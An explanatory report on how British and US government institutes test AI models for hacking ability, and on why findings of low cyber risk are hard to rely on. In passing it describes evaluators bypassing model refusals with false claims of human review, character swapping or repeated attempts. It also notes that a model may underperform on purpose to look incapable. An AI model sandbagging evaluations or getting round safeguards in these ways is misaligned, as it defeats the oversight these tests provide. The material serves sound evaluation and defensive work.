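# How reliable are government findings that an AI model poses low cyber risk?

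## How governments test AI models for hacking ability

Governments test artificial intelligence (AI) models to learn how much they could help someone break into computer systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does this work in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does it in the United States. Some of their published results describe a model as weak at hacking, or as no stronger than models that people already use. A low-risk finding is a published or official judgement like these that a model adds little to what attackers can do. Ministers, companies and security teams have to decide how far to rely on such findings, and that depends a good deal on how the testing works.

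### From a language model to an attacking agent

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a great deal of text. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For example, "firewall" might be split into "fire" and "wall". Developers usually charge by the token, and evaluators cap the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt.

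On its own, a model can only write text, such as advice on how to break into a server. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. For example, if the model writes a command to list the machines on a network, the scaffold runs it and adds the list to the model's input. The model then picks a machine and writes its next command. This loop continues until the attack works, the model stops trying, or the tokens run out. A model working in such a loop is called an agent.

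Early agents were not very good at this. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, described a demonstration by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR told an agent to steal the login details of a volunteer university student and gave it no other instruction. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. Agents have improved quickly since. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimates that in early 2023 the best models succeeded half the time at cyber tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes, and that by mid-2025 they succeeded as often at tasks that would take an expert over an hour.

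Evaluators test agents with two main kinds of exercise. A narrow cyber task is a self-contained puzzle with a checkable answer. For example, the agent might have to exploit a faulty login form on a website to read a secret phrase stored on the server. Hackers call these puzzles capture-the-flag challenges, and the secret phrase is the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many steps, each depending on earlier ones. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps.

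A model capable of hacking may still refuse to do it. Safeguards are measures to stop a capable model from helping attackers, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. For example, a chatbot may decline to write ransomware, and the company that runs it may close the account of a customer who keeps asking.

How well safeguards hold depends on who has the model's weights. Opus 4.6 is a closed-weight model, so customers can reach it only through services that its developer controls. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, alter it and run it on a private machine, and the developer can't monitor or recall the copies. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities.

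### The two institutes and their standing

AISI followed the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government described in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025 and wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, including cyberattacks (Kyle, 2025).

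AISI has no legal right to access models, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers, who often give it access before release. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment.

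Events in autumn 2026 showed how much British testers' access to new models depends on goodwill. In September, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI wrote in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. By October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

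CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the US Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into CAISI (NIST, 2025). A year later, FedScoop noted that Congress had never formally authorized it, though bills to do so were in progress. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In the autumn of 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The findings discussed here use the older name.

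CAISI also depends on agreements with developers. Its predecessor signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can download open-weight models without an agreement, but only after their release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8, about three weeks later.

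### Testing what a model can do and testing what holds it back

Both institutes run two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do without safeguards, and safeguard tests measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past those safeguards. A reader who confuses the two will misread the results.

Evaluators want safeguards removed for capability tests, because a refusal can be scored as a failure. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) argued that outside testers need a "helpful only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse, and the ability to switch off other safeguards. Developers often agree. When AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they compared it with American closed-weight models whose system-level safeguards they had disabled.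 The public versions of those models have the safeguards on.

In safeguard tests, testers leave a model's protections on and try to get around them. Rozen and Godoy reported for Reuters in May 2026 that CAISI got past Anthropic's protections with tricks such as claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or swapping characters in the text. Anthropic fixed these weaknesses. By the end of 2025, AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, though some had become much harder to break. AISI reported a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request.

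People may call a model low-risk because it can't carry out an attack or because its safeguards prevent one. The first reason is stronger, since an attacker who breaks the safeguards of an incapable model gains little. The second holds only until somebody bypasses the safeguards. It offers almost no assurance for open-weight models, so any low-risk finding about one has to rest on its limited capability. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some narrow tasks set by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which got past the refusals by trying the same tasks a few more times.

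### No certificates

Neither institute certifies a model as safe. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It offered its feedback without a warranty of accuracy and left release decisions, and responsibility for them, with the developers. It called itself a "secondary check" and not a regulator. It also lacked the capacity to test every released model, so it might have issued no warning about a model only because it hadn't tested it.

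AISI claimed only that its tests measure capabilities in specific areas, that the results are preliminary, and that the tests can act as an early warning system, helping governments and companies make better-informed decisions. This describes the value of a test that finds a problem. AISI did not claim that a model is safe if a test finds nothing. Eight months later, the AI Security Institute still judged the science "too nascent" for certification.

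CAISI's duties, as listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, cover guidelines, voluntary standards, voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks. The list doesn't include the power to license or approve a model. Semafor, in an August 2026 article on the White House's plans for vetting new models, reported little expectation that anyone could truly certify one as safe.

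### What a low-risk finding looks like

The institutes seldom write "low risk" in so many words. Readers usually infer it from something more guarded.

Governments often report that a model performs similarly to an older one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6, then four months old, on narrow cyber tasks, and to the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. CAISI also found its cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 could still add risk, even if people have used Opus 4.6 for months without disaster, because Opus 4.6 was released behind its developer's safeguards, while anyone can install GLM-5.2 and run it themselves. Based on its comparison, AISI warned that defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's best hacking capabilities may become available without the same safeguards.

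Other findings place a model behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. CAISI wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, "still lags behind leading U.S. models". The two institutes found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leaders in July 2026. These findings are relative to leading models that keep improving, and a model that lags behind them may still be able to carry out attacks. In the same assessment, Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and the evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

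A model may also fall below a threshold for special handling. AISI has worked on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger action to reduce the risk. It has also piloted tiered testing, which starts with quick automated tests and adds longer manual work only if a result is worrying or surprising. Thresholds can depend on things other than a test score. People familiar with the White House's plans told Politico, according to Semafor, that vetting for cyber risk would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper ones. An exempt model would get no finding, which outsiders could easily mistake for a finding of low risk.

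### From a threat to a decision, and the two ways to be wrong

Evaluators begin with a threat, such as a criminal of modest skill who wants to get into a small company's network. They choose or build a test to represent the attack, run the model on it, and use the score to judge what the model could help that criminal do. Then someone, usually not the evaluators, decides whether to release the model, hold it back, or warn the people it might be used against.

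Any of the links can give way:

- The evaluators may have the wrong threat in mind. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor result in one area does not settle the others.
- The test may be a bad stand-in for the attack. Evaluators can't try out large-scale harm directly, so they use proxies, and they then have to show that the proxies are good ones.
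- The score may be too low because the testers did not get the best out of the model. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker could draw out.
- The conclusion may outrun the score. Without detailed work on how a capability leads to harm, AISI wrote, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks".
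- The decision may have little to do with the testing. CAISI was "only peripherally involved" when the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In the House of Lords that month, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records, a peer complained that AISI had found ways around those models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway.

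When the chain fails, it can produce a false negative, which is a low-risk finding about a model that could give attackers serious help, or a false alarm, which is a finding of danger about a model that would have helped them little. Testers can cause false alarms by tuning their prompts and tools on the same tasks they later use for scoring, which inflates the result. AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate for this reason.

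False alarms and false negatives harm different people. A false alarm loses the developer sales and deprives its customers of a tool, including defenders who wanted to use it to find holes in their own systems. The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable shows how disruptive an alarm can be, whether or not that one was sound. One peer told the Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen, and a minister confirmed that the models had become unavailable worldwide. A false negative mostly harms people who had no part in the testing, such as a company whose network a criminal breaks into, and security teams who thought they had more time. If the model has open weights, nobody can undo the release once the mistake is discovered.

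A false alarm is also more likely to be caught than a false reassurance. The developer has good reason to contest a false alarm, and under the AI Security Institute's tiers a worrying result leads to more testing, which may correct it, while a reassuring result from the light tests leads to none. The institute listed as an open question how far light tests can replace heavier ones, given that they may produce false negatives.

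## The argument from poor test results to low risk

A model that does badly on hacking tests may still be dangerous. Evaluators need an argument to get from the score to a low-risk finding, and they seldom write it out in full. It has five premises:

1. The threat scenarios cover the ways the model could cause serious harm.
2. The test tasks are no harder than what those scenarios require.
3. Elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, was at least as good as an attacker's would be.
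4. The model failed.
5. The conditions will last.

If all five hold, the model can't give attackers much help. If any of them is false, the conclusion can be wrong even if the score is accurate.

### AISI's template

AISI published the first full statement of this argument as applied to hacking on November 14, 2024, in a paper written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper was a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long written such cases. AISI's was an "inability" case, which argues that a model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* described this argument as the unstated reasoning behind any claim that capability tests show a system is safe.

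*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. In its worked example, the attacker is a technical person with no security training who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model must not raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To check this, evaluators would use one set of capture-the-flag tasks for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. They would first measure how well people at both levels do with only an internet search, to determine what score would amount to real help. Then they would run the model and document how hard they tried to get good results from it.

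Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence. They offered the template as a proof of concept and did not apply it to a real model.

### How each premise can fail

The template saves work by testing only the easiest scenarios, on the assumption that a model that can't help a novice with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. That assumption is reasonable, but a model can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Scenarios defined by skill don't account for the number of attacks, and a mediocre model could let one criminal make thousands of mediocre attempts. The AI Security Institute estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may never hear of them. For entirely new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues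 rely on monitoring after release and on developers taking the model offline, which they can't do with open-weight models.

A model's failure on a task is evidence that it can't carry out an attack only if the attack is at least as hard as the task. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 attempted 41 tasks to build exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and never got as far as running code of its own choosing. Yet in the same assessment, it completed "The Last Ones" once. An evaluator who ran only the browser tasks might have concluded that the model couldn't carry out an attack. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model is bad at.

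**Elicitation.** How hard evaluators need to work to draw out a model's abilities depends on the attacker. For amateurs, modest effort may be enough. For a state's hackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to use the best known methods, including tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), until more work brings little gain. Even that may not be enough, because a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train on. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators can gain an advantage from access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose most of that advantage once the weights are public or stolen. In its July 2026 tests of open-weight models,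 AISI made no special effort at elicitation and said that it had probably underestimated the models' abilities slightly.

Saying that a model failed a test usually means that it scored below a threshold somebody chose. If nobody measured what human novices and apprentices score, the threshold may be in the wrong place. The model may also have failed because of a broken tool, a refusal or too few attempts, rather than a lack of ability. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues ask for independent review of the results and transcripts.

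A finding of low risk may not last, because it describes one model with the tools available at the time, and someone may later write a better scaffold or fine-tune the model for hacking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm an open-weight model could do downstream. Nobody can recall such a model after release, so its developer has to forecast that harm correctly beforehand.

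The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that probabilities would be more accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is then only 59%. The model might well be harmless in the other 41% of cases, but the test wouldn't have shown it.

### Which models the argument still fits

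AISI wrote in 2024 that the template made a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the dangerous level. Leading models have since passed that level for at least one kind of attack. By July 2026, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed "The Last Ones", with the best two succeeding in six and seven of ten attempts. Nobody can now argue that those models are unable to attack a small, weakly defended network, so their developers have to argue that safeguards keep the risk low.

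The results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could still support a narrower claim, that neither model can carry out such an attack from start to finish on its own. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, and V4-Pro did worse. But even this claim is uncertain, because AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lack hacking skill or because they can't sustain a long task, which a better scaffold might help with. The models are also of some use to a human hacker. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved 39% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges. The full inability argument now applies only to models much less capable than these.

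### "It can't" and "it adds little"

A low-risk finding can be absolute, meaning the model can't do something, or relative, meaning it adds little to what attackers already have. Writers on AI policy call the added risk marginal risk.

Relative claims are necessary for deciding whether to block the release of an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the release adds minimal risk if the model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. But a hospital deciding how much to spend on security needs to know the total risk, which a relative claim doesn't measure. Kimi K3 clearly trailed the most capable American models, reaching step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average compared with their 28.5, yet it could still attack a small company by itself.

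A finding that a model adds little risk is less reassuring when the baseline rises with each release, because small increases compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model raises the expected damage from cyberattacks by 10%, and that evaluators truthfully report each time that it adds little. After ten releases, the expected damage is 2.6 times what it was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) traces the same problem to comparing new models with older AI instead of with people or tools that don't use AI. Competitors' models are an especially bad baseline, because each company can then excuse its own release by pointing to the others.

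A small percentage increase can also mean a lot of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that if heart attacks and shark attacks both killed 5% more people, heart attacks would account for nearly all the extra deaths. Cybercrime is already common, so a small percentage increase means many more victims.

Readers can over-read absolute claims too. A model that can't complete an attack alone may still save a skilled criminal days of work.

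### Why a failure proves less than a success

Breaking into a test network is good evidence that a model can do so with the tools it had, unless it cheated or had seen the solution in training. A failure could mean that the model lacks the skill, but also that it had the wrong tools, ran out of tokens, refused, had bad luck, or underperformed on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper limit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a similar result mathematically. A capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, so anyone who infers inability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperated.

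A model's failure on a hacking test is still evidence that it poses low risk, and Bayes' theorem shows how strong that evidence is. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, so a given model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before any test. A model "passes" if it does badly enough at hacking for the evaluators to call it low-risk.

| | Thorough test | Weaker test |
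|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Harmless models that pass | 760 of 800 (95%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Chance that a model which passes is dangerous | 60 ÷ 820 ≈ 7% | 120 ÷ 880 ≈ 14% |
| Chance that a model which doesn't pass is dangerous | 140 ÷ 180 ≈ 78% | 80 ÷ 120 ≈ 67% |

Passing either test lowers the estimated risk, but the estimate remains about twice as high after the weaker test. The published results could look identical. Readers could tell the tests apart only if they knew how often dangerous models pass each one. Evaluators can't measure that directly because they don't have a set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless.

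More testing helps only if one test can be wrong when another is right. Three independent passes on the thorough test would bring the chance of danger below 1%. But if dangerous models pass because the scaffold lacks some tool, they will pass all three times, and the chance stays at about 7%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the value of a clean result depends on how much more often the procedure elicits harm from dangerous models than from safe ones. If it elicits harm from both 90% of the time, a clean result is no evidence that a model is safe.

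Kaur also found an exception to the rule that a success outweighs a failure, which applies when the question is how often a model misbehaves. Suppose evaluators try 520 prompts to find out whether a model produces harmful output at a given rate or at half that rate. If the given rate is 1%, a run with no harmful outputs is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single harmful output. If it is 0.1%, the single harmful output is 1.7 times as strong as the clean run. Kaur agrees that one reproduced success settles whether a model can do something at all, and that no number of failures can settle this.

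### The attackers missing from the score

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that risk cannot be inferred from capability scores, because it also depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much damage they would do with it. Attackers adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little skill or helps them avoid detection. Benchmarks do not directly measure any of these factors.

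Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried their approach on chatbots used as hackers' assistants. They wrote 100 requests of the kind an attacker might make during an attack, phrased without obvious malice, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk only moderate, because the help sped up known techniques but didn't let novices run whole attacks or let anyone reach far more victims. They also point out that language models are good at writing phishing messages, which criminals use to steal passwords, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out.

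Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves set out the evaluators' reply that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threats. On this view, an ability that is impractical today may become practical after one change in technology, so it makes sense to track many abilities as an early warning. They accept that risk frameworks are incomplete, but answer that researchers have limited time and must choose what to defend against.

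Both sides have a point, but neither gives much reason to rely on a low-risk finding. The objection is mostly a reason not to infer high risk from a high score. It also applies to inferring low risk from a low score, since a mediocre model could do a lot of damage if it's cheap and many criminals adopt it. The phishing data also predate agents that can complete whole simulated attacks.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a way to put attackers back into the risk assessment. It first estimates the risk of an attack without language models, using past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. This also gives claims about relative risk a baseline that doesn't change with each model release.

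### Where companies draw the line

AISI's template left open how much ability is too much. Companies set that limit in their safety frameworks, where they describe what would trigger stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, collected its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Several of these thresholds mention zero-days, which are flaws that defenders don't yet know about.

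| Company | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help, beyond other public research or tools, that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | Automatically taking over a well-protected corporate network; finding and exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage through fraud |
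| Microsoft | High: meaningful help to people of low to medium skill with highly disruptive attacks. Critical: the same for low-skilled people exploiting major flaws, or new strategies for experts against hardened targets |
| OpenAI | High: automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: doing either at a much higher level against hardened targets, with little or no human help |

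Most of these are variations on two worries, that a model will help novices carry out sophisticated attacks or will carry out whole attacks itself. Their wording matters, though. Amazon's threshold is relative to public tools, so a model could stay below it because those tools had caught up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that Microsoft's risk assessment also considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta and OpenAI mostly describe what a model can do, regardless of what other tools are available.

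Several companies also base their risk thresholds on attacks against well-defended targets. Kimi K3's success against a weakly defended network wouldn't meet Meta's standard for taking over a corporate network or OpenAI's for carrying out a whole cyber operation. A company could truthfully report that such a model was below these thresholds even if the model could break into the network of a dentist's office. The Forum adds that nobody has defined "significant" help, and that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the most harm.

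OpenAI has largely stopped relying on claims that its models lack High or Critical cyber capabilities. Its GPT-5 model scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company then began planning as though each new model could reach High. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its safety framework. Under its approach to Astra, OpenAI treats an inconclusive test as a reason for caution, whereas someone arguing from poor scores can easily take it as evidence of low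 risk.

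## The tests, their scoring and what few successes can show

Whether a model "failed" depends on which tasks it was given and how the testers counted its attempts. Recent findings from AISI and CAISI rest mostly on AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, two cyber ranges that AISI built, and public benchmarks such as ExploitBench. Most of these tests include only dozens of tasks or a handful of attempts, so chance can change the scores considerably.

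### Narrow tasks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a full suite of 96 narrow tasks. For comparisons with older models, it uses a fixed subset of 70, which it sorts by the kind of person who could typically solve them.

| Level | Typical solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
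| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The tasks include finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites and breaking weak cryptography. In the July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, each model had five attempts at each task, and AISI reported the average success rate at each level. There were only eight expert tasks, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert score.

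The levels reflect how hard tasks are for people, which may differ from how hard they are for models. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* found that, for a set of graduate-level science questions, the difficulty assigned by the question writers was only weakly related to the difficulty for 22 language models. A model that fails the apprentice tasks might therefore still solve some of the expert ones.

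AISI also converts the results into a time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses of how long the rest would take. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so the suite can't measure the horizon of a model that solves nearly all the tasks.

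An 80% horizon is also a demanding standard for judging risk. A model with a horizon of 16 minutes may still complete a two-hour task one time in ten, which could be enough for a criminal who can keep trying.

### The two ranges

"The Last Ones" starts with the attacking agent already inside the simulated company's network. The machines are spread over four subnets (separate sections of the network), and the agent must reach a protected internal database and steal its data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone, so reports of how far a model got can use either steps or milestones.

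"Cooling Tower" has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical machinery.

AISI has changed its estimate of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the ranges, put it at 14 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* put it at 20 hours, and later publications repeat that figure. The April post refers readers to the paper for details of the range but gives no reason for the change. AISI may have altered the range or revised its guess. Either way, the human time is a rough estimate, so it matters little whether a task that a model has completed is described as taking 20 hours or 14.

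The steps also differ a lot in length. The best attempt in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that these would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours. By that estimate, the first 22 steps average about 16 minutes each and the last ten about 48, so a model that stops at step 16 has done well under half the work.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the agent receives the faulty version of V8, a short description and the fix that V8's developers later wrote, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself.

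Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success. Lee and Brumley instead award up to 16 flags for each flaw, in five tiers.

| What the agent has to demonstrate | Flags |
|---|---|
| It can make V8 run the faulty code | 2 |
| It can trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 |
| It can control memory inside V8's sandbox, a compartment meant to contain attacks | 4 |
| It can reach memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
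| It can take control of the program and run code of its own choosing | 2 |

Software checks each flag using random values that change between rounds, so an agent can't earn credit by claiming success or by copying an answer from the internet. An exploit counts only if it works in all three rounds of a check. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that this gives too little credit to unreliable exploits, which an attacker might still want. But they don't test whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version of the browser or whether an agent could build it into a usable attack tool, so a high score can overstate the danger.

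CAISI runs its own version of the benchmark and reports the share of all available flags that a model captures. This score is easy to misread because models earn flags for partial progress. CAISI and AISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%, even though it never ran code of its own choosing. If all 16 flags are available for every flaw, a model that only ran the faulty code each time would score 12.5%. Lee and Brumley treat running the faulty code as a floor, because the agent can see from the fix where to look.

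Scores may also shift between publications. On July 8, 2026, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published 15 days later, gave GLM-5.2 24% on the same benchmark. The later document doesn't explain the difference, which is nearly three times the standard error. Error bars cover only the kinds of variation that evaluators include in the calculation, and these don't include changes in the setup.

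### Four ways to count

Evaluators who run a model several times have to decide how to combine the results. AISI averages them on narrow tasks. Lee and Brumley run each model three times on each flaw and count a flag if any of the three runs earned it. On the ranges, AISI reports the average number of steps, the number of complete attacks and sometimes the best attempt.

The choice of scoring method matters most for models that succeed rarely. A model that solves a task 10% of the time scores 10% on average, but has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts and a 41% chance in five. Results also varied between attempts in Lee and Brumley's data. On flaws where a model gained control of memory inside the sandbox at least once, it typically did so in about 60% to 80% of runs.

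An average can also hide the result that matters most, a complete attack. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, and the other nine must have averaged about step 15. Its overall average of step 17, reported alone, would suggest only that the model gets about halfway.

The average is the right measure for an attacker who gets one chance, but the chance of at least one success is more relevant for an attacker who can retry. The best attempt shows only what is possible and tends to improve with more attempts, so it doesn't fairly compare models that had different numbers of runs. In AISI's April 2026 results, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had ten runs each at the full token budget, while Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had five.

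### Why a model stalls

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until it stalled at step 11. It may have lacked the hacking skill to continue, or it may have been unable to keep a long operation going. Either problem can produce the same average. Suppose a model has all the skills it needs but makes a fatal mistake at 5% of steps, perhaps because it loses track of a password it found earlier. Its chance of completing 32 steps in a row is 0.95³², or about 19%. At a 10% mistake rate, the chance falls to about 3%. A model that never made such mistakes but couldn't do step 12 would never finish.

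The difference matters for judging risk because the careless model could succeed if a person stepped in whenever it lost track of the task, or if its scaffold kept better notes. But the model that can't do step 12 needs someone to do that step for it or teach it how.

Evaluators can look at where attempts end to help tell a missing skill from forgetfulness. If every attempt ends at the same step, a missing skill is more likely, because forgetfulness should end attempts at many different steps. Evaluators could also start a fresh agent at the step where the others stopped. If it succeeds there, the earlier agents probably had the skill and failed for some other reason.

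When a model gets stuck partway through a test, the later steps also go untested. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the attack. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A later saved version of the model completed the range in three of ten attempts.

### CAISI's common scale

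CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into a single cyber score, using a method based on item response theory. Psychologists developed the theory for exams, where a student who answers hard questions correctly deserves more credit than one who answers the same number of easy ones. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time, from the full record of which models solved which tasks.

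In CAISI's version, only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. On the scale used in its charts, the formula amounts to:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has odds of 1, or a 50% chance of success. A model whose ability is 400 points above the task's difficulty has ten times those odds, or a 91% chance. Chess ratings use the same convention.

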